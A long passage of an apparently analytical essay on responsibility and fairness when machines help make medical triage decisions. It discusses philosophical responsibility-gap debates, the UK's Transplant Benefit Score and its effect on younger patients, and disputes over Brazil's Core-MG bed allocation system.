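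Bombing surrendering soldiers is a crime whoever does it, whereas refusing B a ventilator may be the right decision. A robot that adds up Pittsburgh's points also lacks the unpredictability that worries Matthias and Sparrow, since anyone can check its sums. But responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that companies and bureaucracies have long produced them. When many people contribute to a decision, each may have a good excuse for the result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it could easily arise if one committee wrote a triage table, another adopted it and an outside company supplied the software.

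### One death and four parties

"Responsibility" also covers several things. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) lists five possible gaps from a European Commission report on driverless vehicles. After a harm, there may be nobody to explain it publicly (an accountability gap), nobody to blame (a culpability gap) or nobody to pay damages (a compensation gap). Before any harm occurs, there may be nobody with a duty to make the machine safe (an obligation gap) and nobody developing the habit of taking responsibility for what it does (a virtue gap).

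*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) describes a program that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the past records it learned from, patients with asthma had done better because hospitals sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. The program therefore concluded that asthma lowered the risk of death. Researchers noticed the problem, and no hospital ever used the program.

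Suppose a hospital had used the program. On a busy winter night, a woman arrives with pneumonia and asthma. It rates her as low risk and gives the last intensive care bed to someone else. The supervising doctor, who has 40 other patients, confirms the decision, and the woman dies.

| Kind of responsibility | Developer | Hospital | Supervising doctor | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Can explain how it built and tested the program | Can explain why it bought the program | Can explain why she confirmed the decision | Can display reasons but not answer for them |
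| Culpability | If it should have found the fault | If it skipped checks or overloaded the doctor | If she missed an obvious warning sign | None |
| Compensation | Can pay | Can pay, usually for the doctor too | Usually covered by the hospital | None, as it owns nothing |
| Obligation | Test, warn and repair | Monitor results and provide enough staff | Look at the patient and step in | None |
| Virtue | Can learn to own up to faults | Can encourage staff to report errors | Can learn to take her confirmation seriously | None |

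Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue in *When Doctors and AI Interact* that the machine can bear no responsibility because it is not aware of its decisions as its own. Punishing it would also carry no message, because nobody would regard the death as the machine's doing. Engineers can suspend, reprogram or destroy it, but only to prevent further harm. Verdicchio and Perin compare this to the security measures that courts impose on dangerous offenders who are too mentally ill to be responsible for their crimes.

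The dead woman's family would still have people to blame. The developer should have looked for this kind of fault, and any doctor should know that a patient with asthma and pneumonia needs close attention. A culpability gap would exist only if no careful developer could have found the fault and no careful doctor could have noticed its effect. Even then, the developer and the hospital could explain what they had done, pay compensation and fix the program.

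Careful doctors also make blameless mistakes, such as misreading a scan that any competent colleague would have misread. But Hale is culpable if she gives the bed to the wrong patient because she did not read the file, whereas nobody is culpable if an undetectable fault leads a robot to make the same mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to prevent harm, and that victims may direct their anger at a scapegoat.

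Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, find that responsibility weakens even when a doctor makes the final decision. Their example is the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London. Every four hours, it uses 48 items from a patient's record to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor can reject the advice but cannot control or fully understand how the system reached it. The designers cannot anticipate everything that matters at the bedside, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved "robustly" meets the usual conditions of control and knowledge. But partial control can justify partial responsibility, so this does not show that nobody is responsible.

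### Attempts to close the gap

Some philosophers reply that machines never act entirely alone. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) describes driverless cars and military robots as collaborating with humans who start, supervise and manage their actions. This makes the humans responsible in much the same way as someone who directs other people's work. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) objects that many people may be involved without obviously collaborating. This is a serious problem in hospitals, where the engineer who trained a triage program may never have heard of the doctor who uses it.

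Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want designers to plan for responsibility in advance. What they call meaningful human control requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and to match what people are able to do. A supervisor with 40 other patients and a few seconds per decision does not have this kind of control, even if she is formally in charge. Their approach would make clear beforehand who has to check what, though it would not guarantee that someone is to blame for every death.

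Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises his argument, if we can trace the harm to a human who is responsible for it, there is no gap. If we cannot, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so nothing is missing when we blame nobody. The argument works for a death that has already happened, since a family cannot fairly demand that an innocent person take the blame. But it doesn't help a hospital choose between a system that will cause many deaths for which nobody is to blame and one whose faults people can find. *Mele's Digital Zygote* raises a related objection, that debugging a neural network after a failure does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

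*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people remain responsible despite gaps in their knowledge and control, which are common in ordinary life. It adds a justification that it finds missing from his account, which is that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. On this view, it can be fair to hold the developer of the pneumonia program to account even if the developer only partly understood the danger, because developers who expect to be held to account will test more thoroughly.

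List suggests instead that some machines might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. According to *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, the philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a group can cause harm even when no member is fully fit to be held responsible, for instance because each was blamelessly ignorant. If the group is a company, we might then hold the company itself responsible. But a company has money, and its members can understand a complaint and change how the company behaves. A law could give a triage robot an insurance fund to fill the compensation gap, but the robot still could not understand why B's daughter was angry. Verdicchio and Perin add that many scholars fear such a law would let the humans escape responsibility.

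### The clinician's share of the blame

If people do look for a human to blame, the doctor who confirmed the decision is the easiest to find. Smith and colleagues think blaming the doctor is often unjust. They quote an unnamed IBM consultant who said that Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments, made recommendations, not decisions. On that view, the clinician is the only decision-maker and takes the blame for the software's errors. They call her a "moral crumple zone" because she protects the developer from blame, as the front of a car protects its passengers in a crash.

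They argue that the doctor is in an impossible position. The developer sells the system because it can find things she cannot, and then expects her to catch its mistakes. Suppose the system is right about 95% of patients and she is right about 90%, each decision is a yes or no, and their errors are unrelated. Among 1,000 patients, she and the system will disagree on 140. The system will be right in 95 of these cases and she will be right in 45. If she can't tell which cases she is right about, she should follow the system every time. But then 45 patients will get a wrong decision that she doubted, and their families could ask why she didn't act on her doubt.

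Smith and colleagues hold people responsible for a result if they acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. Developers choose to sell their systems. Clinicians may have less choice if an official body recommends a system, the hospital buys it, and insurers and patients expect them to use it. It may be impossible to predict a particular error by an opaque system, but anyone can predict that it will make some. Developers can also predict that clinicians will miss some of these errors, so warning users cannot transfer all the responsibility to them.

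Smith and colleagues want developers, hospitals and clinicians to share responsibility under criteria agreed before a system comes into use. After a death, investigators would assess what each had contributed, and a pooled insurance scheme could pay the family. A doctor who followed obviously dangerous advice would still be at fault. They admit their argument is weaker if a system can explain itself. An officer who signs off on a Pittsburgh score can check every number, so it is fairer to hold her responsible for what she signs.

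Verdicchio and Perin propose that a doctor may trust a system she uses for its authorised purpose, just as drivers may assume that others will obey the traffic laws until they see clear signs to the contrary. But she must contradict the system if she has concrete and serious doubts about its reliability. Disagreement alone, as in the 140 cases, would presumably not require her to do so. Verdicchio and Perin also reject fully automated medical decisions, partly because patients have a right to an explanation.

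Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and others that clinicians wrongly accept a machine's confirmation of their own first impression in 5% to 30% of decisions. Explanations from the machine did not meaningfully help. A doctor's signature is therefore weak evidence that she exercised independent judgement, and a hospital that relies on it to show who was responsible may be mistaken.

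### When the refusal was correct

Everything so far concerns mistakes, but in the original matched pair, Hale and the robot both refused B correctly. Neither Hale nor anyone behind the robot is culpable. No one owes B's family damages either, unless the hospital caused the shortage through neglect, which it would have done in both cases.

Tigard's reply is convincing here, because no blame is left unassigned. The hospital still has to explain the decision and keep checking that the table and the software work, and humans can do both. The two cases still differ, because Hale may feel that she failed B even though she made the right decision, while the robot feels nothing. Danaher thinks the robot's lack of feeling can be an advantage.

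### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

Danaher defines a tragic choice as a conflict between moral claims that no decision can reconcile, so the losing claim always keeps some of its force. He calls triage perhaps the paradigm case. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, an 80-year-old and a 50-year-old, when she would normally have a duty to save both.

Some philosophers deny that the doctor faces a real dilemma. They say she has no duty to save both patients, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others say she should save whichever patient would gain more years of good health, and that this settles the matter. Danaher answers with Bernard Williams's view that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief, because what you reject can stay with you. If you believe you married on a Friday and then learn it was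 a Saturday, the false belief disappears. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and you choose Aruba, you may still wish you had seen New York. Danaher adds that values such as freedom and equality have no obvious common scale, and that each person is unique, so saving one patient doesn't cancel the duty to the other. He thinks even someone who doubts these claims may be uncertain enough to keep feeling the conflict.

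He describes three ways of coping:

- **Illusionism** means persuading oneself that there was no conflict. This keeps people cheerful and able to act, but it is a form of self-deception and may collapse.
- **Delegation** means passing the choice to someone or something else. The burden may then crush whoever receives it, as happens to the people who screen disturbing posts for Facebook. People who always delegate may also lose the ability to make moral decisions.
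- **Responsibilisation** means making the choice and living with it. This develops moral character, but it invites others to blame the decider for a loss that she could not have avoided.

Delegating a triage decision to a machine causes less suffering than delegating it to a person, because machines do not suffer. New York's plan already spares the treating doctor by giving the decision to a triage officer, but the officer then bears the burden of making it. A robot could spare the officer too, though she would gain little if people blamed her, or she blamed herself, for what the robot did. Danaher therefore wants society to accept in advance that no human has the responsibility to make the choice, which means leaving the responsibility gap open.

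He limits his argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take account of the competing claims. People must still make enough moral decisions themselves to stay good at making them. The argument also would not apply to a machine that could suffer.

### A lottery and other objections

Danaher answers four criticisms. The first is that a lottery would serve just as well. Three sailors on a sinking raft can draw lots to decide who goes overboard, without a machine judging what their lives are worth. Danaher replies that machines can help to run large lotteries, and that people often want a decision based on reasons. This is a good reply for most triage decisions, because drawing lots between people with very different odds of survival saves fewer lives on average, as it would have in the river case. Oddly, Danaher weakens this reply by describing triage as finely balanced and by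 using the division of money between hospitals as his example of a decision that needs reasons.

A written table is a stronger alternative to the robot than a lottery is. It is based on reasons, and an officer who follows it can tell herself that the people who wrote it made the hard choice. If the table already gives her this relief, a robot that applies the same table for her adds less relief than Danaher suggests.

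The second criticism is that whoever delegates a choice remains responsible for it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that if a hospital's managers would be responsible for dividing its budget themselves, they are equally responsible when they let a machine do it. Danaher replies that choosing a decider is different from making the decision. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field are not responsible for where he draws the line. Danaher adds that people who recognise a tragic choice should be slow to blame anyone for it, and that nobody should have been responsible for its outcome in the first place.

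The comparison with the arbitrator is weak. The farmers can leave the decision to him because he answers for it. A robot doesn't, so if the hospital's managers don't either, nobody does. Danaher is right that the managers should not take the blame for B's death if they chose a good system carefully, but they should still answer for the rule it applies, since they knew that patients like B would lose under it.

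The third criticism is that companies could use machines to hide their responsibility, which Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. They accuse Facebook of doing this when it blamed a complex algorithm for allowing advertisers to target antisemites. Danaher replies that if nobody should be responsible for a tragic choice, there is nothing to launder. He also wants social insurance for unexpected harm, and open discussion before any delegation to check that the choice really is tragic. These safeguards are sensible, but the first part of his reply is too quick, because the choice between A and B may be tragic only because the hospital bought too few ventilators. In that case, discussing the robot does little good unless people also discuss the shortage.

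The fourth criticism is that machines can make tragic choices harder to ignore, because programmers have to specify how to trade one value against another. Danaher concedes that this can happen, but says that designers can also build systems that conceal how they weigh competing claims, and that this is sometimes better. This is his least convincing answer. He has said that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system takes account of the competing claims, and concealment makes that much harder to check. Concealment would give the officer peace of mind, but it would also prevent B's daughter from finding a mistake in her mother's score.

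### Moral distress and agent-regret

Relieving staff is still a worthwhile aim. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984 for what nurses feel when they know the right thing to do but their institution prevents them from doing it. People now use it more broadly, including for the distress of a triage officer who did the right thing and still feels terrible. Danaher gives no figures for how much of this distress a machine would remove. A machine might increase the kind Jameton described, because the doctor at B's bedside would have to carry out a refusal she thought was wrong and could not discuss with whoever made it.

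One objection to this relief is that when somebody dies, somebody should feel the loss as their own. Williams gave the best-known account of this feeling in his essay "Moral Luck" (1976). In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident regrets it, but the driver feels a different kind of regret, which Williams called agent-regret, because he hit the child. The driver's friends will tell him, correctly, that he was not to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed too readily.

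Hale may feel the same about B. Unlike the driver, she chose to refuse B, but she too did nothing wrong and is connected to the death in a way a bystander is not. The robot is connected to it in the same way but feels nothing. Does that lack of feeling wrong B or her family?

The robot's lack of regret does not seem to wrong B. If Hale correctly refused B and then died of a stroke before feeling any regret, nobody would say that B had suffered a further injustice. B had a claim to a careful decision and to comfort while she was dying, but not to a doctor's regret. Shrugging off the death would be a failing in the ambitious Dr Marsh, but the robot's lack of feeling isn't a failing of this kind, because the robot never had the capacity to care.

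The patient's family may lose more. Regret might lead Hale to write to them, reread the file in case she missed something, or campaign for more ventilators. A hospital can tell its staff to do all this, but a letter they write only because it's their job may not comfort anybody.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Nyholm and Lang think the people involved with an opaque medical system should voluntarily take some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault, and that using such systems is permissible if they do. This is close to the opposite of Danaher's proposal, and it could preserve some of what Hale's regret provides. In B's case, the director who chose the robot would meet the family, tell them that B had died under a rule she had adopted, and review the case herself. Her regret would be genuine, since she had a part in the death, but it would probably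 be weaker than Hale's, especially after the two-hundredth refusal.

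## One rule applied to every patient

When the hospital director chose her triage robot, she settled how it would rank every patient, from the first it refused to the two-hundredth. Dr Hale decides about one patient at a time and can change her mind between patients. Comparing one decision by the robot with a matching one by Dr Hale hides this difference, because it covers only what happens to patient B and leaves out the other patients each of them will rank. Scale might therefore count against a machine even if a doctor could permissibly make each of its decisions.

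### Choosing before anyone is ill

Philosophers have mostly discussed decisions made in advance by writing about driverless cars. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2015), Patrick Lin observed that people forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a split second, because she had no time to think. Programmers have months to decide how a car will swerve, so Lin holds them to a higher standard. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids add that many people share in this decision, and that they plan for a kind of accident without knowing who will be on the road.

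The programmers of a triage robot make their choices in advance, but so did the people who wrote New York's guidelines five years before COVID-19 filled the city's hospitals. Written rules require choosing in advance, whether a doctor or a robot applies them.

One clear advantage of applying the same rule to every patient is that people can test it before they need it again. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* tested a French intensive care protocol from early in the pandemic on the records of past patients, and concluded that the protocol would limit avoidable deaths if hospitals ran out of beds.

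Choosing the rule in advance also allows a defence that Hale can't give at the bedside. Suppose a triage table saves 60 of every 100 patients and a lottery saves 45. Before anyone falls ill, each person has reason to prefer the table, provided she is equally likely to end up as any of the hundred. Even B might have voted for it last year. But this defence doesn't work for people who already know how the table would rank them. A woman with severe lung disease can work out today that Pittsburgh's table would add points to her score.

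### The second hospital

Suppose one decision-maker in ten ranks patients with a certain rare condition last, for no good reason, and a patient with that condition can try two hospitals. If the hospitals decide independently, the chance that both refuse her is 1 in 100. If both use the same system, and one system in ten has this fault, the chance is 1 in 10.

| Outcome for the patient | Two independent hospitals | Two hospitals with one system |
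|---|---|---|
| Neither refuses her | 81% | 90% |
| One refuses her | 18% | 0% |
| Both refuse her | 1% | 10% |
| Average number of refusals | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average error is the same, and the shared system gives her a better chance of not being refused by either hospital. But she needs only one hospital to accept her, and the shared system makes it ten times as likely that both will refuse. With five hospitals, the chance that all of them refuse her would be 1 in 100,000 if they decided independently, but still 1 in 10 if they shared a system.

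Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, build a moral argument on this kind of case. They think a single arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies. If one employer rejects an applicant for a silly reason, she can apply elsewhere. They are concerned about cases where many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, and the same person is rejected everywhere. Even partial overlap makes repeated rejection more likely. If the second hospital's system repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both refuse the patient once in 20 times, compared with once in 100 for independent hospitals.

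Doctors' judgements are not fully independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and read the same notes, and a patient labelled a frequent visitor in her record keeps that label when she sees another doctor. If every doctor shared the fault in the example, going to a second hospital would not help. So 1 in 100 is the best case for human judgement, and the real figure is probably worse.

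Triage also differs from job applications. When ventilators are short, a second chance for one patient takes a ventilator from another, so hospitals that decide independently spread refusals more widely but don't save more people in total. That can still be fairer than refusing the same group every time. Losing a second chance matters more to people who wait months for an organ, because a patient who can't breathe will rarely reach a second hospital anyway.

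Some of those people do have two chances. American liver patients can register with two transplant programmes, and reviewers can give a patient an exceptional score if the standard one does not reflect her condition. A committee summary by UNOS (2025), which helps run the American transplant network, records a complaint that the same patient may receive a different exceptional score at each programme. The person who complained wanted the score to depend on the risk of illness and death, wherever the patient had registered. The second chance helps one patient but looks arbitrary to another who has registered only once, perhaps because the next hospital is a day's drive away.

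### Britain's liver score

Since 20 March 2018, the United Kingdom has used one formula to rank most adults who need a liver. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that transplant centres previously received offers of livers by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. A patient's prospects therefore depended partly on where she lived and who else was on her centre's list.

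The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a national list. For each available liver, a computer predicts how long each suitable patient would live without a transplant and how long she would live with this liver, counting at most five years in each case. The difference in days is her Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. For example, a patient predicted to live 300 days without a transplant and 1,500 with the liver scores 1,200. Another patient, predicted to live 900 days without a transplant and 1,600 with the liver, scores 700 and ranks lower, even though she is expected to live longer with the liver than the first patient.

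The formula does not determine every allocation. Emergency patients come first, and surgeons can decline a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, reports in its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* that a random draw sends about one liver in ten to a separate list for patients with less common reasons for a transplant. The national ranking covers only livers donated after brain death. Livers from donors who died when their circulation stopped still go to a centre, which chooses the patient. These made up 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, about a quarter.

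The planners had reason to expect the new rule to work. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that they simulated ranking patients by need, by results after surgery and by net benefit, and that net benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life. Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the list did fall in the first two years, while patients survived transplants as well as before. Results over a longer period are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant found that 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme, and between 6% and 12% afterwards, depending on the year. The later figures include the pandemic, which temporarily closed several centres.

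The trouble was that the formula gave younger and older patients very different benefit scores, although the two groups were equally ill by UKELD, the older British measure of the severity of liver disease. Researchers found this in a study published in 2024, using synthetic data alongside the records of patients whom doctors in Edinburgh had assessed for a transplant between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough for the British waiting list.

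| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough to expect a liver before they reached a UKELD of 49, the usual minimum for a transplant. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and continental European schemes in the comparison did not favour either age group.

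Almost all of the gap comes from the prediction about life without a transplant. If older patients do die that much sooner, the formula is working as intended, and some evidence supports this. After 2018, death rates on the list evened out across age groups, which suggests that the old arrangement had been failing older patients. But the researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. Doctors give many of the sickest patients a transplant, so the records don't show how long those patients would have lived without one. Treatment had similarly distorted the records used for the pneumonia program that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.

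The five-year limit also has the moral effect of putting older patients first, although nobody wrote that priority into the rule. A woman of 30 might live another 40 years with a new liver, but the formula counts only the first five, as it does for a man of 65.

### The official response

NHS Blood and Transplant had adjusted the formula several times before the Edinburgh study came out. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports that its statisticians got "unexpected results" when they tried to update the score. They traced part of the problem to the choice of baseline registration year for the predictions. In spring 2021, the liver advisory group agreed to use a later period, and new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023, the statisticians set the weight of one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero. By then, doctors outside the organisation were arguing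 about the score in *The Lancet*. Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues published a reply there that July, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023).

A formal review followed. In March 2025, British Liver Trust invited patients and families to help decide whether the scheme should continue unchanged (*Your voice matters*, 2025). In *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), PSC Support asked for independent experts to examine the formula and complained that the weight of each factor was still unclear. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts. Patients are usually diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, so an age bias would affect them heavily.

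*NLOS*, a statement by the charity PSC Support on a draft of the review from September 2025, indicates that the reviewers agreed with much of this. They linked these patients' longer waits to the scheme's use of age, and recommended that a revised scheme stop using age as an unadjusted factor. They also wanted a simpler score based on need, a tool for calculating it, and a way for patients to appeal. The charity has an interest in these changes, but it cites the recommendations by number and page.

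NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reports that by November 2025 statisticians were working out what effects the recommendations would have. Manas (2025) then announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still relied on the national scheme.

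### Finding and fixing a shared error

The Edinburgh figures took six years to appear, a long time for a young patient to wait, but researchers could produce them only because there was a single formula to test. They could not have asked each doctor who chose recipients under the old system to rank 2,093 patients.

Scattered bias is also hard to detect in any one doctor's record. Suppose a doctor refuses 7 of 50 younger patients and 5 of 50 older ones. That gap of 4 percentage points could easily be chance. If a machine shows the same gap over 5,000 decisions about each group, the gap is about six times the standard error, which is too large to put down to chance. Researchers can find an average bias by pooling the decisions of many doctors, as the audit of 5.3 million emergency visits did. But they would still have to identify the doctors responsible and persuade each one to change, whereas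 the British statisticians removed the hospital factor for the whole country by setting one number to zero.

A careless change to a rule applied to every patient is dangerous because it can affect them all, whereas a doctor who misreads a new form affects only her own patients. On 11 September 2019, an update for kidneys and pancreases accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change affected how many patients appeared on the list for named offers, and it stayed in place for eight days.

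Even when people know about an error, they may not correct it. PSC Support noted that the scheme's managers had left some agreed adjustments undone for more than five years. Until then, the charity wanted centres to keep control of livers from donors whose circulation had stopped, as a "lifeline" that doctors could offer to patients whom the formula served badly. This is the second chance from the two-hospital example, and it survived in Britain because the national rule did not cover every liver. But nobody has to publish how each centre uses its discretion, so a patient whom her own centre overlooks may never find out.

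American heart transplants offer another argument for a common rule. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a proposed score based on five laboratory results and four kinds of treatment device. The current system sorts patients into six levels of urgency, with some placed by exception. In tests on past patients, the new score better predicted who would die without a transplant, scoring 0.807 against the current system's 0.693 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The patients it ranked highest had a 15.7% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% for those at the top of the current list. But the British scheme also looked good in simulation, so the new score could still serve some group of patients badly.

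### The warning about "death algorithms"

Helbing, Beschorner and colleagues (2021), in *Triage 4.0*, give the most pessimistic account of what a uniform machine rule could do. They accept that data and machine learning can improve diagnosis and treatment and make medicine more cost-effective. But they fear that "death algorithms", as their subtitle calls them, will mechanise death and select people by their genes, behaviour or social position, with effects amounting to eugenics or social Darwinism. Because many unintended effects appear only after years, they think nobody can yet reliably rule out disaster. They consider it potentially irresponsible to hand these decisions to machines, and incompatible with human rights.

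The liver scheme supports part of this warning. Its effect on younger patients was unintended, and nobody measured it for years. But deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, and the old zones also had unintended effects. Caution about a new rule has to consider who is dying under the current one.

The fear of selection is more serious. A doctor who is biased against heavy drinkers harms her own patients, but a national formula with the same bias could keep livers from heavy drinkers for decades. The example is plausible, since *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers adding forecasts of patients' behaviour to liver allocation, mainly because they could increase the benefit from scarce organs. Even an accurate forecast would steadily move livers away from one sort of person.

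If a health ministry required a doctor in every hospital to follow a printed table that deducts points from heavy drinkers, the table would select the same people as the algorithm and violate the same rights, if it violates any. Helbing and colleagues have a strong case against such a rule, and it is equally strong whether a doctor or an algorithm applies the rule.

However, the reply that a shared rule makes error visible does not fully answer them. It depends on someone recording the results for each group, outsiders being allowed to examine the formula, and its owners being willing to change it. A company that kept its triage formula secret could spread an error to every hospital that used it, without any of these safeguards.

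### What machines add to a uniform rule

The concern about scale therefore applies to any uniform rule, and the British case is good evidence for this. The Transplant Benefit Score is a formula. Clerks with calculators could have applied it to the same list, though slowly, and the younger patients would have been just as badly off. Testing the parity claim at this level requires comparing two policies, such as a national table applied by human officers and the same table applied by a machine. Comparing the machine with Hale on a single night attributes to the machine alone a disadvantage that the human officers would share.

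Machines do apply a rule more uniformly than people. Human officers can score the same patient differently, so a flaw in their table will harm some patients and spare others by luck. A machine repeats the flaw every time, which harms the patients luck would have spared but makes the flaw easier to find.

Triage software can also produce a uniform rule that nobody chose. The liver scheme had a starting date, a monitoring committee and an address for complaints. But if 30 hospitals buy triage software from different companies that all built on the same language model, patients may face one rule in all 30 without anyone having approved it. A bias that testers have found in that model, such as the one against frequent visitors, could then affect a patient at every hospital, while each hospital believed that the others provided an independent check. Creel and Hellman's point about different algorithms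 with the same data applies here. Written protocols seldom create this problem, because a hospital that copies Pittsburgh's table knows that it has done so.

This concern depends on what hospitals do. They can ask suppliers what their systems have in common and run the same test patients through several products to see whether they make the same mistakes. When two patients' scores are too close to rank with confidence, hospitals can draw lots, so that a small error in the formula does not make the same person lose every time.

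## Who can overrule the machine

Since 19 May 2026, a single system called Core-MG has handled requests for hospital beds and transfers in the public health service of Minas Gerais, a Brazilian state of 21 million people. Two weeks after the launch, Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, went to hospital with suspected gallstones and soon needed intensive care. She waited days for a bed and died a few hours after reaching one. Her family says the system scored her condition too low and doctors could not raise the score. The state says doctors still supervise these decisions.

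### Two accounts of one death

Spider's Web's *Algorytm uznał, że pacjentka nie potrzebuje OIOM-u. Pięć dni później zmarła*, a Polish article, relays the family's account from the Brazilian news programme MG1. Molina sought help on 2 June. She began to lose feeling in her hands and legs, then needed a breathing tube, and started to bleed. Her family asked a court to speed up the transfer. On 6 June a bed became available in Oliveira, about 300 kilometres from her hospital in São João Nepomuceno, and a private plane took her there. The death certificate lists septic shock as the cause, though doctors had also considered botulism, a rare disease of the nerves.

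Her twin sister, the lawyer Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, told MG1 that Molina should have had a score of 10, but that the system accepted only 6.8, no matter how many test results staff entered. Patients with scores of 6.9 or 8 therefore went ahead of her. According to Furtado, the doctor who sees the patient no longer decides how ill the patient is.

The state health department answered that staff had entered Molina in the system immediately and had widened the search to other regions and private hospitals. It also said that Core-MG had not changed the medical criteria or the transfer procedures, and that more than 200 doctors supervise the cases. A Vietnamese newspaper report, Tiền Phong's *Brazil*, carries the same denial.

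These are claims by opposing parties, not findings, but both could be true. The criteria could have stayed the same while the power to depart from them moved from the doctor at the bedside to a doctor in an office, or to nobody. The state's remark about criteria resembles the parity claim, since it implies that nothing important changes if the criteria stay the same. The family is complaining about discretion, the freedom to interpret a rule or depart from it in a particular case. The remark about 200 doctors is relevant to discretion in general, but it does not show whether any of them reviewed Molina's 6.8 or could have changed it.

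A score of 10 might not have saved her. It would have helped only if a suitable bed had gone to someone ranked above her, and even with a bed she might have died of the illness.

### Is Core-MG artificial intelligence?

Core-MG replaced SUSFácil, which Minas Gerais had used since 2006. Under SUSFácil, doctors in 13 regional centres read patients' details and chose where to send them. They handled more than 1.1 million patients in 2024. That year, the state health department (SES-MG) included automating this work with AI and machine learning in *Conheças os desafios de inovação do SUS-MG*, its list of problems for innovators to solve.

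In October 2025, the health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, said that the new platform used AI to filter and cross-check data in the search for beds, according to *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*, published by the state's news agency, Agência Minas. The platform was then still being planned in partnership with a university laboratory. In March 2026, Baccheretti said that AI organises information for doctors and does not replace them, according to the agency's *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões*.

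Official descriptions since the launch are more modest, and neither of the two cited here mentions AI. Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos* explains that the system produces indicators of clinical priority from compulsory fields that hospitals fill in, and matches patients against a map of beds that hospitals update three times a day. Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma* adds that the system makes a first classification and that regulating doctors, who allocate the beds, then reassess each request.

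Officials have said that AI helps to find beds, but they have published nothing that shows machine learning produced Molina's 6.8. A fixed formula could have produced it from the compulsory fields. A doctor who can't change the number has the same problem either way, although European law treats the two kinds of software differently.

### Judges, prosecutors and a public hearing

The first legal challenge came in May. Estado de Minas (2026), a newspaper, reported that a judge had suspended the new system and ordered the state to reactivate SUSFácil immediately. State prosecutors had argued that the change should be gradual and that the new platform could not automatically take over the old one's data. The judge agreed that such an abrupt change breached the principles of efficiency and continuity in public services. His reported reasons did not concern whether software may rank patients.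 It is unclear what happened to the order, but Core-MG was running in June.

On 9 June, the city of Juiz de Fora sued the state. According to *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026), the city alleged that the poor transfer of data had disrupted the queues, that patients were ending up in distant towns where their families could not easily visit, and that more than 700 people had reached its hospitals outside the usual channels. It asked the court to make the state restore normal service and investigate the effects. Mayors and health officials around Passos made similar complaints to Folha da Manhã, describing slow decisions and transfers to distant cities even when, by their account, a suitable service was available nearby.

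*Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) describes a hearing held by a committee of the state legislature on 1 July. The hearing produced testimony but no findings. A prosecutor had received reports that staff struggled to register patients without identity documents, and that wrong information about hospitals could send patients to places unable to treat them. A doctor who allocates beds in the state capital said such cases had already happened. He also said that regulating doctors had no part in designing the system and received too little training before it started.

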